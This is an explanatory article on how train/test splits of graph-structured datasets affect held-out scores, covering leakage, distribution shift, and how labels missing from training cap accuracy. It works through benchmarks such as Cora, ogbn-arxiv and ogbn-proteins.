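# Train and Test Splits in Graph-Structured Datasets: Distribution Shift, Label Coverage and Honest Evaluation

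## What a held-out score measures, and what a missing label does to it

Researchers judge a machine-learning model by its score on held-out data, the examples they kept out of training. The score depends on which examples they held out as well as on the model. This matters most in graph-structured datasets, whose items link to one another, such as papers that cite other papers, proteins that descend from common ancestors, or thousands of facts that mention the same few cities. If researchers split such a dataset at random, related items end up in both the training and test data, and the score tends to be too high. Keeping related items together may leave some of the possible answers out of the training data, which lowers the score for a reason that has little to do with the model's skill.

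### Graphs and labels

A graph is a set of points (nodes) and a set of lines (edges), each joining two nodes. The neighbourhood of a node is the set of nodes that share an edge with it. A node can also have attributes, usually a list of numbers. In a citation graph, every paper is a node, every citation is an edge, and the attributes might record which words occur in the abstract. Researchers also build graphs from data that did not come with one. In a similarity graph, the nodes are data items, and an edge joins any two that are similar by some measure, such as two proteins with nearly the same sequence. A tightly connected group of items in such a graph is a cluster.

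Adamczyk (2022), in *Application of Graph Neural Networks and graph descriptors for graph classification*, sorts prediction tasks on graphs by whether the prediction is about a node, an edge or a whole graph. In each case, the label is the answer the model must give. In node classification, the label is a class, such as the subject area of a paper. In link prediction, the model must complete a fact such as "Marie Curie, born in, ?". The label here is Warsaw, and there are as many possible labels as entities in the graph. A composed question, such as "In which country was the director of *Alien* born?", requires several pieces of knowledge, and its label is either the final answer or the database query that would fetch it. Queries are awkward labels because nobody can list them all in advance, and a query may be new as a whole even though every part of it occurs somewhere in the training data.

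### Training, validation and test parts

A split divides a dataset into training, validation and test parts. The model learns from the training part. Researchers compare variants of the model on the validation part, choose one, and score it on the test part. Choosing directly on the test data can make the test score too high. According to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a variant that wins among many has often won partly by luck, and its later performance is often lower than the score that got it chosen. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes machine learning as depending on this "one simple trick" of splitting the data.

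A held-out score estimates the average error the model would make on new cases from the population where people will use it, but only if the held-out items resemble those cases. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, therefore advise deciding first what will be new when the model is in use (a record, a patient, a hospital) and holding out that unit whole. Their example is 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, that dataset has 30 independent units, not 600. If segments from one person are in both the training and test sets, repeating the split a hundred times gives a very stable score, but it still measures how well the model does on people it has already seen, which is an easier task.

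A random split assigns each item to a part by chance and ignores the links between items. A structured split follows some property of the data, such as date, similarity cluster or position in a graph. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) compares four splits for software that sorts purchase records into product categories. One shuffles the records row by row, another also works by chance but keeps records with the same item description together, and the other two hold out the latest period and entire suppliers. The paper includes the row-by-row shuffle as a deliberately flawed version that resembles common practice, so that the gap between it and the grouped split measures how much repeated items inflate the score. Holding out suppliers measures how the software would do for a new customer whose vendors it has never seen. There is no single correct choice among such splits. *On Challenges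 in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, states that the split determines which form of generalisation an evaluation measures.

### Leakage and distribution shift

Leakage is information about test items that reaches the model in training but would be absent in use. Putting one scan of a patient in the training set and another in the test set is enough to cause it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, list eight types, ranging from having no test set to drawing the training and test samples from the same people. They count shared people as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence between samples. For example, a model that will serve only a clinic's existing patients can fairly be tested on other scans of the patients it was trained on.

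Their survey found leakage errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page listed 648 papers in 30 fields. Both figures count only known cases, so they are minimums and don't show how common leakage is. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets for classifying time series, reports a shared source or an exact duplicate across the split in 41 of them. For another 65, the records weren't detailed enough to rule out a shared source.

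Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of training and test data. It comes in several kinds.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning*, give the example of drug discovery, where the candidate molecules that chemists test later often have core structures missing from the training data. In a graph the edges are part of the input too, so a social network that merely grows denser has undergone covariate shift, even if its members' attributes have not changed.

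Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, without a change in what items with a given label look like. For example, pneumonia is more common in January than in August, but a pneumonia X-ray looks the same in both months.

*A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes. For example, a paper with the same citations and the same words would have counted as "statistics" in one decade and "machine learning" in the next. The survey also discusses the open-set case, where the test data contain classes that the training data lack. An online shop faces this whenever a new line of products arrives.

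Leakage improves a test score, and distribution shift worsens it. *Protocol before progress* (Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, 2026) measured both effects on the same ship-tracking data, using models that predict a vessel's course. Letting the same vessels appear in training and test lowered the one-hour error of two models by 23–30%. Holding out a whole region of sea raised their error to between five and eight times that of a trivial rule that assumes the ship keeps its present speed and direction. Both models used absolute map positions. When one of them used positions relative to the ship's last report instead, sharing vessels lowered its error by at most 9%, and its error in the held-out region was at most 1.2 times that of the trivial rule. The size of either effect therefore depends on the model as well as the split.

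### The ceiling on accuracy

When a model scores lower on a structured split than on a random one, the usual explanation is that leakage inflated the random score and the structured score is accurate. This is often right, but part of the drop can also come from labels that have no training examples, and that part is simple to calculate.

Label coverage is the extent to which the labels on one side of a split also occur on the other. Its most useful single number is the unseen-label share, u, the fraction of test items whose label never occurs in training. Every test item either has a label that occurs in training (a seen label) or has one that does not, so

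accuracy = (1 − u) × accuracy on seen labels + u × accuracy on unseen labels.

An ordinary classifier has outputs only for the labels in its training data, so it gets every item with an unseen label wrong. If a fraction u of the test items have unseen labels, total accuracy is (1 − u) times the accuracy on seen labels, so it cannot exceed 1 − u.

Suppose a classifier scores 90% on a random split and 72% on a structured one, and u, the share of test items whose labels are missing from training, is zero on the random split and 20% on the structured one. Its accuracy on items with seen labels is then 72% / 0.8 = 90%, the same as on the random split, so the whole 18-point fall comes from items it could not have got right. If it had scored 60% on the structured split, its accuracy on items with seen labels would be 75%. Then 15 points of the 30-point fall would come from removed leakage or shifted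 inputs, and the other 15 from missing labels.

The ceiling holds strictly only for models that choose from the training labels. A model that writes its answer as text, or matches an item against a written description of each label, can get an unseen label right. Link prediction is an intermediate case. The model may have an output for every entity in the graph, but it has learned nothing about entities with no training facts, some of which appear in the test set of the WN18RR benchmark.

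Calculating u requires only the labels of the training and test parts. What to do with it depends on the intended use. If new labels will appear in practice, items with labels missing from training belong in the test, and the low score is correct. If the set of labels is fixed and some are missing from training only because of where the split fell, the low score is a result of the split.

### Why structured splits lose labels

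A structured split can assign each whole cluster to training with probability f, independently of the others, and otherwise to test (leaving validation aside for now). A label whose items lie in k clusters is then absent from training only when all k go to test, which happens with probability (1 − f)^k.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items and 200 labels, with 50 items per label. Each label's items lie in 2 equal clusters of 25, and f is 0.8. The chance that a label is absent from training is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so about 8 of the 200 labels are missing. All 50 items of each missing label are in the test part, where they make up about 400 of roughly 2,000 items. So u is about 20%, and no ordinary classifier can score above roughly 80%.

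The figure rises from 4%, the number people tend to have in mind, to 20% because a randomly chosen test item's own cluster is already in the test part. The item's label is unseen if the other k − 1 clusters of that label are there too, which has probability (1 − f)^(k − 1). With k = 2 this is 1 − f, the share of the data set aside for testing.

With f = 0.8 throughout, the number of clusters per label makes an enormous difference:

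| Clusters per label (k) | Chance that a label is absent from training | Expected u | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 0.16% | 99.84% |

If a random split instead assigns each of a label's 50 items to training or test independently, the label is absent from training with probability 0.2^50, about 1 in 10^35, so u is effectively zero. The dataset, the labels and the 80/20 proportion are the same in both splits. The only difference is that the random split assigns items one at a time instead of in larger groups.

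In real datasets, labels differ in k, so u is an average of (1 − f)^(k − 1) over the items, and labels confined to one cluster raise it the most. If a tenth of all items carry such labels and every other label is widely spread, u is about 10%. Chance also affects u. In the example, if exactly 80 of the 400 clusters go to the test part, the expected u is 19.8%, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. Running the same splitting script with two different random seeds could easily produce ceilings of 75% and 86%, and someone comparing the two scores might credit the difference to the model.

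The obvious remedy is stratification, or splitting the data so that each label keeps roughly the same proportion in every part. This is easy when items can be moved individually. When whole groups must stay together, Baygin and colleagues warn that perfect stratification may be impossible, and it is impossible for a label that lies in a single cluster. Algorithms that partition a similarity graph while balancing the labels can only look for a good compromise.

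### Labels with no test examples

The opposite gap, labels with no test examples, gets less attention, although it is much larger in the example. A label has no test examples when all its clusters go to training, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% when k = 2 and f = 0.8. So about 128 of the 200 labels have only training examples, 64 have one cluster on each side, and 8 have only test examples. The test score does not measure how well the model learned those 128 labels. A classifier that failed on all of them could get the same accuracy, as long as it did not wrongly assign test items to them.

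Published benchmarks can lack test examples for categories that appear in training. FormStruct-Bench, which tests how well models recover the structure of forms and tables in documents, assigns each template entirely to training or test so that no layout occurs in both. According to *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), government and immigration forms made up 26.53% of the training templates and business forms 16.33%, but the test part had no templates from either domain. Education rose from 8.16% of the training templates to 27.27% of the test templates. The test part has only 11 templates, so each accounts for about 9 percentage points of a domain's share. Domains are not strictly labels, but the gap is the same. The paper limits its conclusions to the domains that the test covers, which seems the right response.

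Overall accuracy can hide the fact that a label is missing from the test set, while per-label scores reveal it, sometimes in a confusing way. Recall is the fraction of a label's items that the model gets right, so with no test items of that label it is zero divided by zero. AUC (the area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen item with the label receives a higher score than a randomly chosen item without it. If no test item has the label, there are no pairs to compare, so AUC is undefined too.

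The score depends on how it is averaged. A micro average counts every item equally. When each item has one label, micro-averaged recall is the same as accuracy. A macro average is the plain mean of the scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) interprets macro recall as the probability that the model is right about an item chosen by drawing a label at random, then an item with that label. The two averages can differ a good deal. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) work through an example with three classes of 800, 150 and 50 items. They report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of a label's predictions that are correct). The micro average is 0.890 and the macro average is 0.707, because F1 for the smallest class is only 0.444.

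A macro average needs a value for every label, and an undefined value has to go somewhere. Go back to the 200 labels, and let the classifier get 90% of the items right for each of the 64 labels that occur on both sides. Its accuracy is 72%. Its macro recall could be any of these:

- 0.90, if the average covers only the 64 labels that occur on both sides;
- 0.80, if it covers the 72 labels that occur in the test part, 8 of them with a recall of zero;
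- 0.29, if it covers all 200 labels and software enters zero for the undefined ones;
- 0.93, if it covers all 200 and software enters one.

The predictions are identical in all four cases. Such differences also occur in practice. In the same metrics guide, Baygin and colleagues ran the widely used library scikit-learn on data in which one of three classes was absent. They got a macro F1 of 0.667 when the library inferred the list of classes from the data and 0.444 when they supplied the full list. Dropping the undefined labels is perhaps the most defensible convention, but it silently changes an average over 200 labels into an average over 72. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* faces a related problem, because people had annotated some of its purchase records only with a broad category. In one corpus, only 39.9% of the rows could be scored at the most detailed level, compared with 100%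 at the broadest, so the paper reports the number of rows behind every score there. Reporting the number of labels in a macro average would take one extra column.

### Why label-shift corrections cannot help

Statistical methods for correcting a classifier when label frequencies change between training and test do not repair a split whose training set is missing labels. They require every label in the test data to appear in the training data too, a condition that Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) state explicitly in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

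Write p(y) for the frequency of label y in training and q(y) for its frequency in the test data. Their method uses labelled training data, unlabelled test data and any already trained classifier, and it rests on three assumptions:

1. Items with a given label look the same in training and test, which is label shift as defined above.
2. Every label with q(y) > 0 also has p(y) > 0. In words, a label that occurs in the test data must have positive probability in training. This is the support condition.
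3. The classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it predicts each label for items of each true label, is invertible, so that no label's pattern of predictions is a mixture of the others'.

Under these assumptions, the classifier makes the same kinds of mistake on the training and test data. How often it predicts each label on the test data is therefore a weighted sum of the unknown label frequencies, with known weights, and solving a set of linear equations recovers those frequencies. Their example is a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease, which by January flags 5% of patients. Suppose the detector flags 60% of true cases and 0.04% of everyone else (rates chosen here for the arithmetic). If q is the share of patients who now have pneumonia, then 5% = 60% × q + 0.04% × (1 − q), so q is about 8.3%, higher than the 5% the detector flags. One can then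 retrain with each example weighted by q(y)/p(y), the ratio of its label's test frequency to its training frequency, so that pneumonia cases count for more.

If a label has p(y) = 0, the weight q(y)/p(y) divides by zero, and there are no training examples to apply it to. The label's column in the confusion matrix holds only zeros, so the matrix has no inverse. If someone leaves the missing label out of the equations, the method can return a plausible but wrong answer. Suppose the test data are 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, and the classifier knows only A and B, never confuses them, and labels every C as A. It predicts 60% A and 40% B, and the method reports those same proportions. A test set with 60% A, 40% B and no C could produce the same predictions, so the error can't be detected from them. More recent versions have the same limit. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its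 Information Geometry* (2025), for example, still starts from the same linear equations over a fixed list of labels.

Progress is possible under stronger assumptions. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, allow one new class to appear among the unlabelled test data, while the known classes change only in frequency. They prove that the frequencies are recoverable if, for instance, the new class never overlaps with any known class, or if each known class has some region of inputs where no other class occurs. Their method improved accuracy by 10–25% over earlier ones across seven datasets. However, it puts everything new into a single class. In the example of 200 labels, items from all 8 missing classes would be grouped together, and none of them would get its correct label.

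Even that much depends on the known classes keeping their appearance. A structured split gives no reason to expect this, since it tends to change the inputs and the labels at once. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) studied this combination in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*. They prove that once the known classes may also change in appearance, it is no longer enough for each known class to have its own region. For any algorithm, there are cases that could in principle be solved without error but where its expected error is at least one half. To recover a guarantee, they had to assume that the new class is fully separable from the known ones and that the known classes stay within the range of inputs that the training data cover.

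## Classifying nodes: training sets chosen by quota, chance, date or structure

Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation graphs that researchers have long used to compare node classifiers. Each paper's attributes record the words it uses, and its label is its subject area. Cora has 7 subject areas, CiteSeer has 6 and PubMed has 3. All three graphs are small by present standards, and the largest, PubMed, has 19,717 papers.

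Tests on these graphs are usually transductive, meaning the test nodes are in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. In an inductive test, the test nodes are new to the model. A transductive test suits a library classifying the rest of a collection it already owns, but it leaks information when used to estimate how well a model will classify papers not yet written.

The leak occurs because of how the usual models work. A graph neural network (GNN) builds a numerical summary of each node by combining its attributes with those of its neighbours. It does this once per layer, so a two-layer network draws on nodes up to two edges away. During training, such a network therefore uses the words of every test paper within two citations of a training paper.

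### Twenty papers per class

The standard 2016 split of the three graphs uses 20 papers from each class for training, which makes 140 papers for Cora, 120 for CiteSeer and 60 for PubMed. In each graph, another 500 papers are used for validation and 1,000 for testing. Every class appears in training, so the unseen-label share u is zero.

The quota distorts the class frequencies instead. Cora's largest connected component has 2,485 papers, of which 726 belong to the largest class and 131 to the smallest. In the training set, each of the seven classes has the same share, 14.3%. In a common variant, 30 more papers per class go to validation and the rest to the test set, so the largest class makes up 31.7% of the test set and the smallest 3.8%. A test paper is then about eight times as likely to come from the largest class as from the smallest, but the quota trains the classifier as if the two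 were equally likely.

This is almost pure label shift, provided the 20 papers from each class are drawn at random. The method of Lipton and colleagues can correct this kind of shift because every class has training examples. It would weight papers from the largest class by 31.7/14.3, or about 2.2, and those from the smallest by about 0.27.

The quota also requires information an annotator would not have. To put 20 papers of each class in the training part, someone must already know the class of many more. A person labelling Cora papers at random would need to label about 380, on average, to find 20 in the smallest class. If that person stopped at 140, the set would have about 41 papers from the largest class and 7 from the smallest. The chance of finding none from the smallest class would be only about 1 in 2,000, so for Cora the quota does more to balance the classes than to ensure that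 each one is covered.

Coverage becomes a problem when there are many small classes. Cora-Full, a larger version of Cora, has 70 classes, and a quota of 20 training and 30 validation papers per class leaves nothing to test in a class with fewer than 50. Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, dropped three such classes and kept 67. Their scores on that dataset are therefore for a slightly easier problem, without the rarest labels. A class with 51 papers would be kept but have only one test paper, so its recall could only be 0% or 100%.

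A purely random training set of the same size, 1,340 of the 18,703 papers, would have kept every class in the dataset, but some classes might have had no training papers. It would have missed a class of 49 papers about 3% of the time and a class of 15 about a third of the time.

### A second draw from the same graph

For some years researchers compared new models only on the standard split, which is one random draw among many. Shchur and colleagues tested how much the comparisons depended on it. They trained four types of GNN. The simplest, the graph convolutional network (GCN), averages over a node's neighbours with fixed weights. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The other two were MoNet and GraphSAGE, which they trained in three variants. They also tested four baselines, two that ignored the graph and two that ignored the attributes.

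The eight datasets were the three standard graphs, Cora-Full, two co-authorship graphs and two graphs of Amazon products often bought together. For each dataset, the study drew 100 random splits with 20 training and 30 validation nodes per class, and trained each model from 20 random initializations per split. Every model had the same training procedure and hyperparameter search.

In a smaller experiment, they ran the models on the standard split and on one other random split with parts of the same size. Test accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

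| Model | Cora, standard | Cora, other | CiteSeer, standard | CiteSeer, other | PubMed, standard | PubMed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE (max pooling) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

In the standard split, GAT has the highest accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer, and GCN has the highest on PubMed. In the other split, GCN is best on the first two and MoNet on PubMed. The best model leads by at most 1.3 points, while GCN's accuracy on PubMed changes by 9.5 points between the two splits. PubMed's training set has only 60 papers, 0.3% of the graph, so accuracy depends heavily on which papers are chosen.

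A fair comparison therefore has to compare models on the same splits. Shchur and colleagues set the best accuracy on each split to 100%, expressed the others relative to it, and averaged over all splits and datasets. GCN came first with 99.4%, ahead of MoNet (99.0%) and GAT (95.9%). Part of GAT's deficit came from its initial weights rather than the splits, since 138 of its 2,000 runs on one Amazon graph ended below 40% accuracy. The models and their ranking are now dated, but the size of the variation between splits still matters to anyone who reports a one-point gain on a single split.

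### Splits by date

*Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of larger graphs, moved to splits that follow how people would use a model. One of its graphs, ogbn-arxiv, has 169,343 computer science papers in 40 subject areas. Papers published until 2017 are used for training, those from 2018 for validation, and those since 2019 for testing (*Graph Sparsification via Mixture of Graphs*, 2024). The score therefore measures how well a model trained on the existing literature classifies new papers.

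Under a date split, class frequencies differ between training and test papers because subject areas grow at different speeds, and no quota ensures that the training set covers rare areas. Graph structure differs too, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023) confirms that the training papers in ogbn-arxiv are more central in the citation graph than the test papers.

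However, the split doesn't perfectly serve its purpose. A paper has no citations on the day it appears, but in a transductive test, a paper from January 2019 already has citations from later test papers, and a GNN can use them.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) built several versions of the same dataset for *GOOD*, a benchmark of distribution shifts on graphs, to see which shifts hurt performance most. They used two properties of each paper, its publication year and its degree (its number of edges). To create a covariate shift, they sorted the papers by one property and cut the list, so that the training and test papers had different values. To create a concept shift, they selected papers so that a given value of the property occurred mostly with certain labels in the training set and with other labels in the test set.

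They trained a GCN ten times on each version and tested it on two sets, one from the same pool of papers as the training set and one from the shifted papers. It scored 73.0% on a random split.

| Property | Type of shift | Accuracy, unshifted test papers | Accuracy, shifted test papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication year | Covariate | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| Publication year | Concept | 74.8% | 67.3% |
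| Degree | Covariate | 77.5% | 58.9% |
| Degree | Concept | 75.3% | 63.0% |

Sorting by year lowered the score by less than 2 points, while sorting by degree lowered it by more than 18. For this model, a paper's age mattered far less than its number of links, although a date split sounds like the stricter test.

The 18-point figure compares two different sets of papers. The unshifted test papers in the degree split were easier than average, with an accuracy of 77.5% against 73.0% for the random split. The loss is 14 points when measured from the random split. Every drop from "in-distribution" to "out-of-distribution" accuracy has this ambiguity, since some nodes are harder to classify whatever the model trained on.

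On the sorted-by-degree split, Gui and colleagues tested seven methods designed to resist distribution shift and found almost no difference. All seven scored between 57.5% and 59.1% on the shifted papers, compared with 58.9% for ordinary training. Changing the split affected the score ten times as much as changing the method.

Label frequencies probably also changed unnoticed in one of their benchmark's datasets, which consists of university web pages in five classes. The split holds out whole universities. Accuracy was 38.3% on pages like the training pages and 14.3% on the held-out ones, while uniform guessing would get 20%. If the held-out pages were merely unfamiliar, accuracy should fall towards 20%. A lower score suggests that the model often predicted classes that were rare in the test set. Gui and colleagues treat this as a covariate shift, assuming that a page's university is unrelated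 to its class, but sorting real data cannot guarantee that. Bazhenov and colleagues similarly object to the whole scheme because pure covariate or concept shifts seldom occur in practice.

### Splits by position in the graph

Most graphs have no dates, so Bazhenov and colleagues split nodes by the structure of the graph itself, a method that works on any dataset. They compute a score for every node and sort the nodes by it. They divide the first half of the list, which counts as familiar, at random into training (30% of all nodes), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets. They keep the second half in order, using the next 10% of nodes as a shifted validation set and the last 40%, which are the most extreme, as a shifted test set.

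They use three scores.

The **popularity** split ranks nodes by PageRank, the share of time that a random walker would spend at each node. The walker usually follows a random edge, but with probability α jumps to a node chosen uniformly from the whole graph. The PageRank values π solve π = (1 − α)AD⁻¹π + αp, where A is the adjacency matrix, D is the diagonal matrix of degrees and p is the uniform distribution over nodes. The model trains on nodes with high PageRank and is tested on nodes with low PageRank. This imitates a company that labels its most visited pages first.

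**Locality** uses the same walk, except that every jump returns to the node with the highest PageRank. The walker spends most of its time near that node, so the training nodes form a compact region around it and the test nodes lie far from it. A web crawler that starts at one page and follows links would collect data like this.

The **density** split uses the clustering coefficient, the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other. A node with d neighbours and γ edges among them has a coefficient of 2γ / (d(d − 1)), so 4 neighbours with 3 edges among them give 6/12, or 0.5. The training set consists of nodes with high coefficients.

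Bazhenov and colleagues trained a simple GNN on eight datasets and compared its accuracy on the familiar and shifted test parts. They also repeated the experiment with a larger familiar part. They express each drop as a share of the familiar accuracy, not in percentage points. On CoraML, another version of Cora, accuracy in the locality split fell from 84.5% to 72.1%, which is 12.3 points and counts as 14.6%. The average drops were:

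| Familiar : shifted nodes | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 4.4% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| 70 : 30 | 3.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 90 : 10 | 6.4% | 1.0% | 10.6% |

Locality is the hardest shift when the nodes are cut evenly and the easiest when only a tenth of them are shifted. The worst case in the even cut was a graph of Amazon photo products, where accuracy fell from 93.7% to 64.7%. In the 90 : 10 version of the same graph, accuracy did not drop. Bazhenov and colleagues explain that the larger region covers nearly the whole variety of the graph, so distance from one particular node stops mattering. For popularity and density, the smaller test part contains only the most extreme nodes, and the losses grow. The type of shift is therefore a poor guide to a split's difficulty unless the proportions are also known.

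Missing or scarce labels could explain part of the locality figure. Bazhenov and colleagues compared the class frequencies of the two halves in three datasets. The frequencies differed very little under the popularity split, somewhat under the density split and most under the locality split, with large differences for some classes. That ordering is unsurprising, because a compact region of a citation graph tends to cover few subjects. A larger region covers more, which would help explain why the locality drop shrinks from 13.6% to 1.0%. Separating this effect from that of distance would require u for each split and accuracy per class.

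### Cutting a graph into blocks

The locality split grows one region from one node. Researchers who need several regions often use METIS, an algorithm that partitions a graph into blocks of similar size with few edges between them. Little information therefore passes between blocks, which makes them attractive as training and test sets.

The trouble is that linked nodes often share a class, so an algorithm that keeps linked papers together will also keep classes together, even though it doesn't use the labels. In the experiments of Shchur and colleagues on Cora, a baseline that passed the training labels along the citations and ignored the papers' words reached 74.4% accuracy, while a neural network that used only the words reached 58.2%.

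The strength of this effect depends on the graph. In *Multi-label Node Classification On Graph-Structured Data*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured the average overlap between the label sets of linked nodes, from 0 (no shared labels) to 1 (identical sets). It was 0.76 in a graph of co-authors labelled by research area and 0.10 in a graph of bloggers. A block from the co-author graph should therefore have much more skewed labels than a block from the blogger graph.

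Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Subgraph Federated Learning for Local Generalization*, provide a detailed example. In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train a model together without showing one another their data. Each client trains on its own data and sends its model's weights to a server, which averages them. Kim and colleagues used METIS to cut each of five graphs into one block per client plus one extra block that took no part in training. With three clients on Cora, the number of papers per class was:

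| Class | Client 1, training | Client 2, training | Client 3, training | Extra block, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 41 | 222 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 68 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 136 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 208 | 6 | 28 | 107 |
| 4 | 33 | 74 | 13 | 87 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 42 | 166 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 9 |

Some of the zeros come from Kim and colleagues' edits to the METIS blocks. To test missing classes, they picked some of the rarest classes in each client's block and removed any papers it had from those classes. They did not edit the extra block this way, and it is still very uneven. It has 2 papers from class 2, which has 383 papers in the other blocks. In the Amazon photo graph, the extra block has no products from one of the eight classes, and 77% of its products come from a single class.

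The table lets us calculate how much accuracy is lost to missing labels. A model trained only on client 1's papers cannot recognise classes 5 and 6, which make up 175 of the 605 papers in the extra block, so its u is 29%. For client 2, u is 38%, and for client 3 it is only 0.3%. These values limit average accuracy to 77.5%. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on each client separately and tested it on the extra block, the average accuracy was 10%. Missing labels therefore account for less than a quarter of the errors. The rest must come from classes that are present but scarce in training, and from differences between the surroundings of the training and test papers. For client 1, four-fifths of the training papers belong to class 3, which makes up 18% of the test papers.

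Pooling the three clients' papers would give every class at least 45 training examples and make u zero. Whether a METIS split loses labels therefore depends on how many blocks go into training, as in the earlier calculation with clusters per label. Class frequencies would still differ after pooling, with class 5 making up 6% of the training papers and 27% of the test papers.

Kim and colleagues test the same model in four ways. The first test uses ordinary held-out nodes in each client's own block. The second adds new nodes from classes that the client already has, and the third adds nodes from classes missing from its training data. The fourth uses the extra block. On Cora with three clients, their method, FedLoG, scored 86.0%, 73.4%, 64.7% and 50.5% on these tests, respectively. Reporting only the first score, the conventional benchmark result, would hide the lower scores on the other three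 tests.

In the missing-class test, clients that trained alone scored 0.0% on all five datasets, whether there were three, five or ten of them, which matches the ceiling for u = 100%. Averaging the clients' weights, the simplest federated method, scored 39.0% on Cora with three clients, but only 11.2% with five and 6.5% with ten. FedLoG scored 64.7%, 49.5% and 40.4% in the same settings. On PubMed, averaging scored at most 0.2%, and FedLoG scored between 10.7% and 22.9%.

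FedLoG scores above zero on the missing classes because other clients have examples of them. Each client condenses every class into 20 artificial nodes, and the server averages these across clients, giving more weight to clients in which the class is common. All clients then train on the averaged nodes, so a class absent from a client's own papers is still represented in its training data. The share u is 100% if one counts only the client's own papers and zero if one counts everything that shaped the model. Any report of u should state which count it uses.

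### Proteins without labels

In ogbn-proteins, another graph from *Open Graph Benchmark*, the nodes are 132,534 proteins and the edges are biological associations, such as physical interaction. The task is to make 112 yes-or-no predictions for each protein, one per function, since a protein can have many functions or none. The proteins are split by species, so the test proteins come from species that are absent from the training set.

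Zhao and colleagues found that 29.12% of the training proteins and 89.38% of the test proteins have no label. One likely reason is that biologists have studied some species far more than others. If so, many of the missing labels mean that nobody has checked for a function, not that the protein lacks one. The same kind of protein could then have a recorded function in a training species and none in a test species, which is a concept shift caused by incomplete records.

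The benchmark's score is the AUC averaged over the 112 functions, excluding any for which AUC is undefined. A protein with no label for a function counts as lacking it, so AUC mostly compares labelled proteins with unlabelled ones.

Suppose the test part has 1,000 proteins, of which 894 have no label, and 20 of the 106 labelled ones have a certain function. A model that detects only whether a protein has any label gives all 106 labelled proteins the same score and the others a lower one. Each of the 20 proteins with the function then outscores 894 of the 980 without it and ties with the other 86. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is (894 + 43) / 980, or about 0.96. On a set with the training part's mixture, where only 29% of proteins are unlabelled, the same model would get about 0.67. Among labelled proteins alone it would get 0.5, the same as random scores.

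A real model can't recognise labelled proteins perfectly, so the example is a worst case, but it shows how a high average AUC on this split can come largely from predicting which proteins people have studied.

Zhao and colleagues go further, writing that a model that answers "no" to every question will already get a high AUC. That is true of accuracy, which would be 98% in the example, but a model that gives every protein the same score gets an AUC of 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. More persuasively, their experiments showed that longer training raised the AUC while average precision and F1, which depend more on finding the proteins that do have a function, fell or stayed the same. A simple check would be to compute the AUC again on labelled test proteins only and report both values.

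Another dataset in the same collection, ogbg-ppa, shows that a split can hold out species and still keep every label in training. Each item is a small graph of protein associations from one species, and its label is one of 37 taxonomic groups. The test species are new to the model, but each belongs to one of these groups. This works because a species is smaller than a group, whereas a block in a METIS split of a citation graph can be larger than a whole class.

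### Letting the model answer "none of these"

When a split leaves some classes out of training, there is an alternative to repairing the split. Researchers can keep the unseen classes in the test on purpose and let the model answer "none of the known classes". This is open-set recognition. A correct rejection counts as a success, so accuracy becomes

(1 − u) × share of seen-label items labelled correctly + u × share of unseen-label items rejected.

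If a classifier can answer "none", its accuracy is no longer capped at 1 − u. The earlier classifier scored 90% on seen labels but 72% overall, because u was 20%. Suppose that, with this option, it rejects 70% of the unseen-label items and wrongly rejects 5% of the seen-label items, all of which it used to get right. It now scores 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 70% = 82%. A model that rejected everything would score 20%, so it is more informative to report accuracy on seen-label and unseen-label items separately than to combine them.

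This approach suits uses in which new classes really do appear. It is harder to justify when a class is missing only because of where the cut fell. In the setting of Kim and colleagues, other clients know the class, the correct label is obtainable, and a rejection would be a failure to use it. (They also have a test called "open set", but the name refers to nodes that no client had during training. The classes of those nodes are known to at least some of the clients.)

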